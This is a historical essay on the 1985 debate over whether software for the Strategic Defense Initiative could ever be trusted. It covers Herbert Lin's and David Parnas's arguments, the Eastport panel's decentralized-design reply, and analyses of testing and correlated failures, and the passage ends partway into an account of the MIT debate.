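# Herbert Lin and the 1985 dispute over trusting missile-defense software

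## What was "Star Wars", and how did its software become a public dispute?

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme on defense against nuclear missiles. President Ronald Reagan launched it in a televised speech on 23 March 1983, and the press soon nicknamed it "Star Wars" because many of the proposed sensors and weapons would have orbited the Earth. The United States never built the defense. In 1985, when the work was at an early stage, the physicist Herbert Lin, the computer scientist David Parnas and others argued publicly that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software for such a defense, because its first full trial would be a nuclear war. Other computer scientists, some of them just as eminent, thought this was wrong or at least premature.

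### The programme and its two goals

In 1983 the United States had no working defense against Soviet long-range missiles. It had built one in the 1970s, Safeguard, but soon shut it down, partly because a single Soviet rocket could carry several warheads and so overwhelm it. The country relied on deterrence, the threat to strike back, to protect its cities. Reagan wanted an alternative and asked scientists for "the means of rendering these nuclear weapons impotent and obsolete". In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) later quoted that phrase above his list of what the software would have to do.

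In 1984 the Pentagon put its work on lasers, sensors and interceptors under one new office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO). That work had been scattered among the armed services, the national laboratories and the Pentagon's own research agency. According to a history in the collection of the Reagan Library (2025), the combined effort at first got slightly less money than the separate projects would have received, though the administration planned to increase the budget quickly. SDIO was to assemble the technologies into a layered defense, and from the start it had orders to keep its research within the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union. By July 1985, SDIO hoped to spend $33 billion over six years, Mohr (1985) reported in the *New York Times* article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*. Congress had cut $400 million from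 the previous year's request and looked likely to cut more.

It was less clear what the money would buy. Read literally, the speech called for a defense that protected the whole population, which is a very demanding standard. If 10,000 warheads were launched and the defense stopped 99 percent of them, 100 would still arrive. On a more modest reading, the defense only had to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, which a much leakier system could do. Reagan used the modest version in 1985, when he described SDI as a search for technologies with "potential for strengthening deterrence", as quoted in Adams's *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*. Some critics thought the programme's supporters switched between the two versions as it suited them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Two Roads to Security* (1985) called the defense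 of missile sites the "fall-back face" of Star Wars, and called substituting it for population defense a "debaters' shell game".

SDIO eventually put both goals into one timetable, quoted in *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment. A first deployment in the 1990s would reduce Soviet confidence in the outcome of an attack, a second would protect many military targets, and only the third would "eliminate the threat posed by nuclear ballistic missiles".

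Adams, an Air Force captain who surveyed the software dispute in a 1990 master's thesis, attributes part of the confusion to these rival readings. Parnas took the president at his word, so he wanted software that people could have "extremely high confidence" in. Danny Cohen, who chaired the advisory panel that Parnas left, considered any real progress towards a missile defense a major accomplishment. People with these two standards could agree on every technical fact about a program and still disagree about whether it was good enough to build.

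### What the software had to do in half an hour

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Its rocket engines burn during the boost phase, roughly the first three to five minutes. Satellites can easily see the hot exhaust, and all the warheads (as many as ten) are still on board, so one hit destroys them all. Once the engines stop, a small carrier vehicle releases the warheads one by one, along with decoys. In the midcourse phase, these coast through space for around twenty minutes. A light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same kind of path there and can be hard to tell apart. In the terminal phase, the last minute or two, the warheads and decoys fall back into the atmosphere. The air slows the light decoys, making them easier to distinguish, but by then the warheads are nearly on their targets.

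SDIO wanted to shoot at missiles in every phase of flight. The boost phase was the most valuable, because each missile that survived it would release many warheads and decoys. According to Adams, a full attack would involve several thousand missiles, which would release tens of thousands of warheads and roughly ten times as many decoys.

Battle management is the computing that combines the sensor reports, assigns weapons to targets and coordinates the defense during an attack. The lists of tasks that Parnas and Mohr give translate, for a single missile, into something like this:

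- notice the launch in the satellite data, and decide whether it is an attack and where it came from;
- compute the trajectory and the likely target;
- choose a weapon that is in range and not busy with another target, and aim it;
- judge from the sensors whether the shot worked, and if it did not, shoot again or hand the target on to the sensors and weapons of the next layer;
- after the carrier vehicle has done its work, sort the warheads from the decoys and start over with each warhead.

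The software would do this for thousands of missiles at once, with deadlines it could not miss, and people would have almost no opportunity to correct it.

A specification is a statement of what a program must do in every situation it may meet. Writing one for a missile defense is much harder than it sounds. Adams points out that "Shoot down Soviet missiles" leaves open how the program should tell a Soviet missile from anybody else's, and what it should do about a Soviet missile on its way to East Germany. Someone has to think of such cases beforehand and decide what the program should do.

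A bug is an error in a program. The word usually means a place where the program departs from its specification, but the specification itself can be wrong, and then a program that follows it perfectly will still do the wrong thing. Reliability is how consistently a program does what its users need. Software is trustworthy if people have good grounds, before using it, to believe that it will not fail catastrophically.

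A program could in principle be reliable without being trustworthy, if it happened to be right but nobody could know that it was. Much of the dispute was about this distinction. In August 1985 John McCarthy of Stanford, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, complained that critics were calling the SDI programs impossible to write and debug. Parnas answered that he claimed something much weaker, that "we cannot know that the program has been debugged", in a message that Neumann (1985) circulated by email in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*. He had told Mohr more bluntly in July that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it".

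### How large a program?

A Pentagon study raised doubts about the software before SDI's opponents did. In 1983 the Pentagon asked a team under James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, which technologies a missile defense would need. The fifth volume of the Fletcher report covered battle management and data processing. According to Adams, it concluded that the battle-management software would be more complex and more difficult than any software yet produced for civil or military use. The estimate at that time was 10 million lines of code, where a line is roughly one instruction written by a programmer.

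Another estimate, from work at the Rome Air Development Center, an Air Force laboratory, was 24.61 million lines. Jim Horning, a computer scientist who spent a day with SDIO's advisory panel in August 1985, wrote in a trip report to Neumann that the members mentioned that work "contemptuously". Adams cites later analysts whose estimates exceeded 40 million. The highest figure, as many as 100 million "error-free" lines, appeared in the news pages of *Science* in April 1985, in a passage that the essay *Star Wars* reproduces. The same article quoted Edward Wegman of the Office of Naval Research, who did not want "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake.

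The estimates differ by a factor of ten, and none is reliable, because nobody had a design to count from. The system's weapons and sensors were still undecided, so a figure given to two decimal places mostly reflects the formula used to produce it. Parnas and the Fletcher team both expected the largest software project anyone had attempted. They disagreed about whether money and research could overcome the difficulty.

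### 1985: Lin's papers and Parnas's resignation

Lin was a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In February 1985 he finished a draft titled *Military software and BMD: an insoluble problem?* BMD stands for ballistic-missile defense, the general name for any system that detects, tracks and destroys missiles or their warheads in flight. The draft circulated widely. Later that year MIT's Center for International Studies issued a replacement, *Software for ballistic missile defense* (Lin, 1985), which dropped the question from the title. The library's record still has an "important note" that this version supersedes the draft, and it also mentions a sheet of errata. By August one subscriber to Neumann's digest was complaining that another mailing list had already discussed "the Lin paper" and the Parnas resignation, and that there was no need to repeat the discussion.

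Lin also wrote for readers outside the field. His *Technology Review* article, which was circulating by mid-July, quoted Major Simon Worden of the SDI office on how the Pentagon might get round the problem. Worden said that a human programmer could not do the job, so artificial intelligence would have to write and debug the software. That month Lin told the *New York Times* that "no program works the first time". His fullest popular treatment, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985), appeared in *Scientific American* in December, with a warning under its title that reliable software for such a defense "may be impossible". Parnas reached a similar conclusion by a separate route.

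Parnas made the subject national news. He was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and an American citizen with secret clearances. He had worked for the US Navy on and off since the early 1970s, including on the navigation and weapon-aiming software for the A-7 attack aircraft. In May 1985 SDIO invited him to join its Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management. By Mohr's count the panel had nine members, each paid $1,000 a day. Those who stayed later took the name Eastport group, and the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) lists among them professors from Princeton, Caltech and Berkeley and a retired Air Force general. Parnas (1988), in *SDI*, describes the panel's task as recommending a research programme that would solve the computing problems of a space-based defense.

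Parnas went to one meeting, spent two weeks writing position papers on the problems he saw, and concluded that the panel was not going to solve them. On 28 June he resigned in a letter to Commander James Offutt, SDIO's deputy director for battle management, and attached eight short essays. "Most of the money spent will be wasted," he wrote. He told Offutt that scientists had a duty to inform the president and the public that they had "no technological magic" to offer. He also predicted that SDIO would easily find software experts to disagree with him, since many saw the programme as a "pot of gold" for research and enjoyed the puzzle. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) quotes the letter's description of the meeting, where Parnas "could see the dollar figures dazzling everyone".

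The *New York Times* ran the story on 12 July. Two days later, the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that the panel had ten members and called the resignation the first known case of a scientist quitting after SDIO had hired him. *American Scientist* printed the essays in full that autumn, and *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal, reprinted them in December. The essays also reached the White House. The Reagan Library's *Matlock Chron (Approved/Disapproved) September 1985 (3/6)* (1985), a folder from the files of Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, contains the letter and several of the essays.

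The first replies from inside the programme conceded much of the criticism. Offutt told Mohr it was "probably true" that current ways of writing programs would not be reliable enough. But he said SDI was a research programme meant to find better ways, and he was convinced that computer simulation could provide realistic tests. Charles Seitz, a Caltech professor on the panel, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the defense was "either feasible or infeasible". Horning's trip report is the best evidence of what the panel thought in private. By his account, the members accepted that present techniques could not produce the software the Fletcher report had in mind, and that artificial intelligence would not make it possible. But they did not accept that the problem had to stay in that form. Richard Lipton of Princeton asked how anyone could call the panel's proposal impossible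 when the panel did not yet know what it would propose.

That is a fair question, because by July Parnas had judged only the kind of system described in Reagan's speech and the Fletcher report. The panel still hoped to switch to a different kind.

McCarthy (1985) was harsher, writing in a letter of 31 July that the scientists making these claims were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. Parnas's career in weapons software makes that motive seem unlikely in his case. His politics did shift, but apparently afterwards. In an interview two years later, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) said that SDI had opened the eyes of "the voluntarily blind like myself" and that he wanted no more American military contracts. He had expected to lose his existing ones and was surprised when he did not. McCarthy's suspicion is more plausible for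 the group that took up and circulated Parnas's essays.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list that Severo Ornstein and some colleagues at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto used in 1981 to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Ornstein had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerized American air-defense system. Stanford researchers joined, the group chose its name in the summer of 1982, and it soon had local chapters around the country. Finn and DuPont, who interviewed early members and read the archives, found that the founders modelled the group on an association of anti-nuclear doctors. They also found a persistent disagreement over whether the group should say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work, a question raised by Lucy Suchman, an early leader. Brian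 Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted to concentrate on the limits of computers, where members could speak as experts, and his view mostly prevailed in the early years.

CPSR was an anti-nuclear group making technical arguments, and McCarthy was right that for many members the opposition to nuclear weapons came first. This is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't settle whether they are correct.

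CPSR members said much the same about SDI itself as Lin and Parnas, that the software would be too large and complex to trust and nobody could test it properly. Jonathan Jacky, who also wrote for the group's newsletter, made the case to a general audience in "The 'Star Wars' Defense Won't Compute", published in *The Atlantic* in June 1985, a few weeks before the Parnas headlines. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky (2023) writes that he believes it was the first article in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI.

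CPSR's more distinctive worry was about who, or what, would decide to fire. A defense that attacks missiles in their boost phase has a few minutes at most, which leaves hardly any time to consult the president. The group's training material for speakers described SDI as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly. Ordinary early-warning systems give false alarms, but people have some time to check them. If the alarm were connected to weapons and there were no time to check, a false alarm would set off the weapons. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had already argued in 1984, writing about a separate Pentagon programme on artificial intelligence, that computer systems may act inappropriately in situations nobody anticipated and so should not make decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

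In an early newspaper advertisement, CPSR warned that computer failure and human error, alone or together, could start a nuclear war by accident. Its Madison chapter wrote a paper on the subject for a 1983 symposium on the medical effects of nuclear war. In February 1984, with CPSR's advice and endorsement, a computer professional named Clifford Johnson sued the Secretary of Defense, arguing that procedures for launching missiles on an electronic warning alone took away Congress's constitutional power to declare war. *Star Wars* (Rycroft, 1985), written for a Canadian group with similar aims, gives a historical example of the danger they all had in mind. Four alarming military reports once reached Washington together, and General Andrew Goodpaster reportedly feared that they might trigger NATO's plan for a massive nuclear strike. All four turned out to be mistaken or to have innocent explanations.

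This applies less directly to SDI than to the launching of nuclear missiles. At the panel's August meeting, Horning heard someone point out that a malfunctioning defense could at worst shoot down an innocent launch or satellite, because its lasers would not penetrate the atmosphere and it would control no nuclear weapons, unless SDIO adopted one proposed scheme that used them. This is a good reply to the idea of a computer starting a war outright, but a weaker one if the satellite is Soviet and the two countries are already in a crisis.

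CPSR's other theme was professional duty. Parnas was closest to the group on this point, although Finn and DuPont note that he did not share all its objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. If the people best placed to see that a project could not work were also the people it would pay, somebody had to speak against their own interest. Parnas later subtitled his account of the affair "A Violation of Professional Responsibility". In late 1985 an assistant professor at Berkeley raised the same concern in a petition circulated in the computer science division, *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. It called the programme "technically dubious and politically unwise" and said that university scientists were already being invited to apply for its money.

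## Why did Lin and Parnas say the software could not be trusted?

Lin's argument follows the stages of building a large program, from specification and design to testing and debugging. At each stage he described a difficulty programmers already knew from other military systems and explained why a missile defense would make it worse. The longest version is his 81-page MIT paper. Adams goes through the shorter Scientific American version stage by stage, mostly in paraphrase, so the wording and perhaps some of the emphasis are Adams's.

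### Specification and design

Developers will miss some of the situations that an attack could present, however carefully they write the specification. The program will have no instructions for those situations, and the omissions are hard for reviewers to catch because nothing on the page is wrong.

Most large programs leave out cases their programmers did not foresee, and programmers usually add them after watching the program in use. In a missile defense, the important cases would depend on Soviet planners, who would have years to study the system and good reason to do something its programmers had not thought of. They might spread the launches over several hours or explode a few warheads early to blind the sensors.

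Adams cites an estimate that about 80 percent of the errors in large real-time systems (programs that must respond within fixed deadlines) come from faulty requirements and flawed designs. If that is roughly right, careful coding can prevent only a minority of the errors. Testing has a similar limit, because a program that matches a wrong specification will pass tests based on that specification.

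In the design stage, programmers turn the specification into procedures and divide the work among the parts of the system. Lin worried that parts which work well separately can fail together when the whole system is near its limit. He cited an exercise of the World Wide Military Command and Control System, the network that American commanders used to exchange messages with forces around the world. The message rate was satisfactory in routine operation, but performance fell drastically when the exercise connected additional regional centres.

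This can happen without any part breaking. In one standard model of a queue with random arrivals, the average delay is 1/(c − a) minutes, where c is the number of messages the line can handle per minute and a is the number that arrive. A line that can handle 100 messages a minute delays each one by an average of 1.2 seconds when 50 arrive, 6 seconds when 90 arrive, and a minute when 99 arrive. Someone who had measured the line only at 50 messages a minute would have little idea how long the delays become near capacity.

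Pearson, in a history of the command system, describes a network in this condition. A review in the late 1970s found that its computers ran close to capacity in normal times, as did those at the sites that had agreed to serve as backups. In November 1978, after gunmen killed Congressman Leo Ryan in Guyana, military staff in Washington and Florida were holding a teleconference over the network when a thunderstorm cut the power in Florida. The power soon came back, but the Florida computer still listed the Washington team as signed on, and its software did not let a user sign on twice. Technicians eventually got round this by giving the team a new code name, but by then it had been out of contact for more than an hour.

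The rule against signing on twice was sensible, but apparently nobody had considered how it would affect users after a power cut. They needed about twice as long to get around it as a Soviet missile would have needed to reach the United States.

The comparison isn't perfect, since Pearson also describes fragmented management, computers about six years older than similar ones in private industry, and officers who avoided computing because it led to few promotions. SDI would have had newer machines and far more money. Pentagon officials also said that the network's nodes had been available 95.5 percent of the time during the Guyana crisis. But average availability is the wrong measure for a missile defense, which is useful only if it works during one particular half hour, when the load would be heaviest.

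### Testing and debugging

Programmers normally find faults like these by running the whole system under realistic conditions. For SDI, this would have required thousands of missiles in flight at once, with decoys, nuclear explosions in space and an opponent trying to defeat the system. Engineers could test sensors and interceptors separately, try them against a few missiles, and simulate the rest on computers.

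In Adams's summary, simulation and testing work for small problems but are of limited use for large, interconnected systems. The people who write the simulation also have to guess about Soviet weapons, and they will probably make the same guesses as the people who write the defense software. If both groups assume the wrong cooling rate for decoys in space, the defense will do well in every simulated battle, and the mistake will come out only in a real one. This is why Lin's remark in The New York Times (1985) that no program works the first time had more force for missile defense than for other software, which can usually be fixed and run again after it fails.

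Martin Moore, a software analyst at RCA, objected in Neumann's digest that people already relied on programs nobody could test fully. Moore had written most of the central software for the system at Cape Canaveral that destroys rockets that stray towards populated areas. A full test would mean blowing up a missile on purpose, and it would be terrible either to destroy a rocket wrongly or to fail to destroy a stray one, yet he considered the risk of failure acceptably low. His example is a good argument against the idea that no one should trust a program without a full test. But the Cape Canaveral software had a much narrower job than missile-defense software would have, and the engineers who built the rockets were not trying to fool it.

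Testing is useful only if programmers can remove the faults it uncovers. In a real-time system, many faults are hard to reproduce because they depend on the exact order and timing of events. Parnas mentions a space shuttle flight that, despite extensive testing, could not start because of a rare combination of sequences. Debugging can account for almost 70 percent of a software project's lifetime cost, according to Adams, and repairs introduce new faults.

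Suppose each repair removes one fault and adds a new one with probability p. Clearing one fault then takes one repair, plus a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The sum 1 + p + p² + … equals 1/(1 − p), so clearing N faults takes N/(1 − p) repairs on average.

| Chance that a repair adds a fault | Average repairs needed to clear 1,000 faults |
|---|---|
| 5 percent | 1,053 |
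| 15 percent | 1,176 |
| 50 percent | 2,000 |

Adams gives the range as 5 to 50 percent. The scan of the thesis garbles many characters, so the lower figure may have lost a digit, and 15 percent would be at least as believable. The difference hardly affects the argument, because even at 50 percent the extra work is finite and a well-funded programme could pay for it.

The calculation assumes that testers find every fault, which was not possible for SDI. Suppose they find each fault, old or new, with probability q. The average number left is then N(1 − q)/(1 − pq). If a program starts with 1,000 faults and testers find 99 percent, about 11 remain when p is 5 percent and about 20 when p is 50 percent. Perhaps none of these matters, or perhaps one of them disables the whole defense. No one could confirm the 99 percent figure either, because that would require knowing how many faults there were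 originally.

A thousand faults is also a low number for a system of this kind. Adams reproduces a projection for a command program of one million lines, a tenth of the length the Fletcher team estimated for SDI. In that projection, the cumulative total passes 6,000 errors over about seven and a half years.

### What Lin concluded

In his *Technology Review* essay, "The Software for Star Wars: An Achilles Heel?", which Adams quotes, Lin wrote that no one could "know with certainty" how the software would behave in a large attack. Judging from the record of other large systems, he concluded that the public should have "very little" confidence in a system that no single person could understand and that nobody could certify as free of errors or test in operation.

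He claimed only that a president who had to decide beforehand whether to depend on the software would have had no good way to tell whether it would fail, not that it was bound to fail.

The point about certainty is weak by itself, since nobody is certain that a new aircraft will fly either. The argument depends mostly on the track record of large programs, which tend to go wrong when people first use them in earnest. The first such use of SDI's software would be in the war. To reject the conclusion, a defender of SDI would have to show that the software could differ enough from earlier large programs for their record not to apply, or that some kind of test could replace real use.

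Supporters often gave the quicker answer that engineers had gone on to do many things experts had called impossible. Lin replied in the same essay that this proves very little, since being called impossible does not make a thing possible.

### Parnas on why software is different

Parnas began with a more basic question than Lin did, asking why software engineers have a worse record than other engineers. Bad programmers are part of the answer, but Parnas thought that even the best programmers could not avoid the problem.

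Traditional engineering deals mostly with continuous systems, in which a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. If a beam holds ten tonnes and also holds twelve, it will hold eleven. Safety margins depend on this continuity, which lets an engineer make the beam twice as strong as it needs to be and stop worrying about small errors in the calculation.

Engineers cannot give software a safety margin the way they can thicken a beam. A program is a discrete system that moves between separate states, and its behaviour in one state may be no guide to its behaviour in the next. A program that has correctly tracked 10,000 objects, and 12,000, may still fail at 11,000. The usual illustration is the Mariner 1 probe to Venus, which controllers had to destroy shortly after launch in 1962 because of a single wrong character in a program. Adams says it was a period in place of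 a comma, though other accounts blame a missing hyphen or overbar.

Before computers, engineers built discrete systems with few enough states to test them all. Computer chips have enormous numbers of states, but a chip consists largely of copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each kind of circuit exhaustively. Large programs also have enormous numbers of states, but they lack this repetition. A program whose behaviour depends on 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2⁶⁰ combinations, about a billion billion. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take more than 36,000 years.

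Parnas discussed two ways to cope. Programmers can divide the software into small modules and analyse them one at a time, which helps, but the modules still interact in more ways than anyone can follow. Programmers can also use mathematical logic instead of the mathematics of continuous functions, but in 1985 the resulting formulas were often harder to understand than the programs they described.

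Spare copies don't help much either. According to Adams, Parnas told a Senate subcommittee in December 1985 that duplication protects against parts that break independently. If the design is wrong, the spare has the same flaw.

### Six features of the SDI software

All of this applies to any large program, yet people rely on large programs. So in the second essay, Parnas listed six features of the proposed battle-management software and explained why each would undermine confidence.

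| Feature of the SDI software | Why it undermines confidence |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how the targets and decoys will behave until the battle | Programmers must build assumptions about enemy weapons into the software, and the enemy can change the weapons |
| The attacker may damage or jam the network of computers, sensors and weapons | Programs have coped well with failures only where the failures were rare, independent and predictable, and where there was spare capacity and some slack in the deadlines |
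| Nobody can test the system realistically | No large system has gone into service without such tests, and even thoroughly tested aircraft software shows bugs in battle |
| The war is too short for repairs | Software becomes reliable through changes in the field; the US Navy flies programmers to its ships by helicopter |
| The deadlines are absolute, but the workload depends on the enemy | Programmers guarantee deadlines by planning for the worst case, and here nobody can work out the worst case |
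| Many contractors keep changing many sensors and weapons | Difficulty grows with the size of the system, the number of separately changing parts and the number of connections between them |

Much of this table repeats Lin's argument in a different order, but the rows on damage and deadlines add to it. To illustrate the deadline problem, suppose a computer needs one millisecond to update the track of each object and must update every track once every ten seconds. It can follow 10,000 objects. If the attacker releases 20,000 balloons, the computer will miss deadlines even if its program is correct. The designers could buy ten times the capacity, but balloons are cheap, and the attacker can choose how many to release after the designers have settled on a capacity.

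### Why better methods would not rescue the project

SDIO's answer to the software problem was research, and four of the essays discuss the proposed research. Parnas based them partly on his own project. In 1977 two Navy laboratories asked him to build a second version of an existing real-time program using the methods that academics recommended. The laboratories expected this to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985.

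Parnas did not consider the project a failure. The team had shown that programmers could write complete and precise requirements for military software, and other groups had copied its documents. But each of the recommended methods was "easier to pronounce than to carry out". They reduced errors and the need for testing but eliminated neither. They also worked best for people who had built something similar before. The team had unexpected trouble designing a module to hide the mathematical model of the Earth's shape from the rest of the program, because nobody had designed one like it. The designers of SDI's battle-management software would have no earlier system to learn from.

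This is the most persuasive of the four essays because it comes from someone who believed in the methods and had spent eight years trying to apply them, though it is still evidence from a single project.

Parnas distinguished two meanings of "artificial intelligence". Some people used the term for any program that solves a problem which previously needed human intelligence. He had seen outstanding work of this kind, but each program was carefully engineered for one problem, and there was no general technique that SDIO could borrow. Others meant rule-based programming, in which researchers turn human experts' rules of thumb into a program and add another rule whenever it fails. Parnas thought this produced programs whose behaviour nobody could predict. A widely cited success, a program for configuring VAX computers, had reportedly become a "maintenance nightmare". For some SDI tasks there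 were also no experts to ask, since nobody had practice at telling warheads from decoys in space.

Automatic programming meant that people would write only the specification and a computer would produce the program. Parnas pointed out that the phrase was as old as computing. In the 1940s it referred to a machine that punched the right holes in a paper tape, and later to programming languages such as FORTRAN. Each step reduced the detail programmers had to handle, which prevented some errors. None helped a person who did not know what to specify, and not knowing what to specify was the main problem with SDI.

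Parnas raised the same difficulty in his essay on program verification, the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen by 1985 dealt with programs of well under 500 lines, and the Fletcher estimate of 10 million lines was more than 20,000 times that. But he was more concerned about the specification. If it left out a Soviet tactic, even a perfect proof would not show that the software could handle that tactic. The defense also had to keep working after the enemy had destroyed some of its equipment. In 20 years Parnas had seen one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and he found its assumptions extremely unrealistic.

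The advisory panel did not dispute this part of the case. According to Horning's trip report in Neumann's digest, its members did not expect automatic programming or verification to solve the problem either.

Parnas's last essay is about money. Several people had told him that they knew nobody could build the software, but that the programme should continue because it might pay for good research. He called this a pretence and said the Pentagon managed software research badly in any case. He also complained that nobody on the panel had built battle-management software, and that every member stood to gain if the programme went on.

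### Where Parnas went further than Lin

Lin wrote cautiously of what "may be impossible", while Parnas stated his view without qualification. Even if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, Parnas wrote, "I could not do it", and he did not expect 20 more years of research to change that. He found it "inconceivable" that anyone could give a convincing proof for even a small part of the software. According to the introduction to the essays, many computer scientists believed that such systems "cannot be built", which is a stronger claim than that they could not be trusted.

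Parnas did not always hold to the stronger claim, and he had made only the weaker one in his August reply to McCarthy. In a later letter to the magazine *IEEE Computer*, which Adams quotes, he dismissed arguments about error rates, because a program with very few errors can still fail when customers first use it. He wrote that for the software to be good enough, "we have to know, with high confidence, how good it ..." a position consistent with Lin's.

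The weaker claim, about trust, is much easier to defend than the prediction about 20 years of research, which rests on Parnas's judgment of his own field. Other experts could reasonably judge it differently. The argument about trust depends more on the conditions in the table. SDIO could have changed some of those, for example by reducing the number of connections between the parts or buying spare computing capacity. But under any design, the programmers could not have known in advance what the Soviet decoys would look like, and they could not have rehearsed the war.

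## How did SDI's advisers and supporters answer?

The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas had left, gave the most detailed answer. Its members met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and published their report that December. They concluded that the computers and battle-management software for a missile defense were within reach of technologies that "could be developed within the next several years". They also called battle management the "paramount" problem of strategic defense and thanked Parnas by name for his help.

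The panel agreed with much of Parnas's argument, even though it seemed to contradict him flatly. Its members wrote that software of this size would inevitably contain errors and that nobody could test the whole defense except in a war. They expected no breakthrough that would let programmers write the well-known "10 million lines of error-free code".

SDIO's contractors had produced ten studies earlier that year. The panel also judged that the designs it reviewed were not feasible, because they needed overly sophisticated software and nobody could test them adequately. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as a late addition costing less than 5 percent of the total, although the Fletcher report had warned against this. They had also copied that report's idealized model, in which every sensor and weapon has all the information it might need.

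The panel claimed that the software would be feasible if SDIO chose a different kind of defense. It more or less admitted that this was a matter of judgment. Its members wrote that people can predict fairly accurately whether a software design will work only if they have built something quite similar, and nobody had built anything similar to this system.

### Giving up tight coordination

In a tightly coordinated defense, the parts depend on constantly shared, consistent information. The panel proposed doing without most of this coordination and organizing the defense like an army, in which the commander-in-chief does not direct each soldier.

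A few satellites over a launch area would form a battle group. They would combine their sensor readings perhaps every hundredth of a second, track the missiles, choose targets and fire. They would send only a summary to the next level up, which might combine the summaries from many groups about once a second. Commanders at the top would still decide whether to release the weapons, and could arm some groups but not others.

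This is plausible because missiles move much more slowly than radio signals, and a satellite does not immediately need details about missiles far outside its range. The panel contrasted the defense with a bank, whose records are wrong if they omit a single transaction. A satellite that loses its data can rebuild them from the next sensor readings.

Satellites that choose their targets independently waste some shots. If 1,000 interceptors each picked one of 1,000 missiles at random, about 368 missiles would get no shot, because others would get two or more. Satellites can do better than chance by using data from their own sensors. In the panel's preliminary analysis and simulations, satellites choosing independently needed only about 20 percent more shots than a perfectly coordinated defense. With a fixed supply of shots, they would destroy about a sixth fewer missiles.

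The panel thought this well worth paying. Sensors and weapons would cost far more than software, so designers would be tempted to save on hardware by writing cleverer programs. The panel warned that the country might then end up with a cheaper defense "that simply does not work". For the same reason, it wanted plenty of computing power in orbit so that programmers could use simple, brute-force methods.

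But the 20 percent figure covers only the choice of targets during the boost phase. In midcourse, the panel still wanted satellites to share information so that no area on the ground would face too many warheads at once. Its members conceded that this would be hard to test directly and that SDIO would have to rely on simulation. Some supporters later dropped the boost-phase qualification. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989) applies the 20 percent to a "completely decentralized" defense with no coordination of weapons.

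### Can tests of the parts stand in for a test of the whole?

The panel based its case for testing on a comparison with America's own nuclear missiles. Nobody has fired them all at once, but military planners still trust them. If one type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners expect about 80 percent of those missiles to hit in a war. The panel argued that SDIO could judge a defense made of independent battle groups in the same way, by testing each group.

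Twenty tests give only a rough estimate of the hit rate, but it matters more whether failures are independent, meaning that one missile's failure does not make another's more likely. If the true rate is 80 percent and failures are independent, 1,000 missiles will almost always score between 760 and 840 hits. Without independence, the total could be far lower, even if the average is the same.

If a defense has ten battle groups that fail independently, each with a probability of 0.1, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in 10 billion.

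| What makes the groups fail | Average number of groups working | Chance that all ten fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate faults, each with probability 0.1 | 9 | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared fatal flaw with probability 0.1 | 9 | 1 in 10 |
| Separate faults with probability 0.1, plus a shared fatal flaw with probability 0.001 | 8.99 | about 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who tested one group at a time would see a success rate of about 90% in every row. A shared flaw with a probability of only 0.001 makes total failure about ten million times as likely as separate faults alone would.

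The panel considered missile failures independent because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. But two missiles that share a flaw can both fail without either affecting the other. Tests have a good chance of exposing such a flaw in offensive missiles, because a missile does nearly the same thing in a test as it would in a war. A battle group's job, however, depends on what the enemy launches, so ten groups could pass every test and then all mistake the same new decoy for a warhead.

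Lin raised this objection with Martin Moore, the Cape Canaveral programmer, who had assumed that platforms would fail independently when he calculated the reliability of a 100-platform defense. Moore accepted the point. In the RISKS-FORUM Digest's *RISKS-1.10* (1985), he published a new table for "coupled" failures, in which whatever defeats one platform is likely to defeat others. If the cause of one failure has a 70 percent chance of defeating each of the other platforms, the odds are about even that at least 30 of the 100 will respond correctly. At 99 percent, there is almost no chance that even five will. He added that he had no idea how common such failures would be compared with independent ones.

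The panel proposed having different companies build different groups with different hardware and software, so that an error in one was unlikely to recur in the rest. It asked SDIO to check whether programmers working separately tend to make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write a program to the same specification, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have by chance. Diversity probably still helps with coding errors, but it helps much less with a wrong guess about Soviet decoys, because every company would get its information from the same intelligence agencies.

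### The debates at MIT and Stanford

CPSR's Boston chapter had already brought the two sides together at MIT in the autumn of 1985. Parnas and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist known for criticizing how computers were used, argued against Seitz and Cohen. Some of the audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, mentioned that the defense would maintain "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Computers that are far apart and exchange messages with delays can't easily keep identical records, especially under attack.

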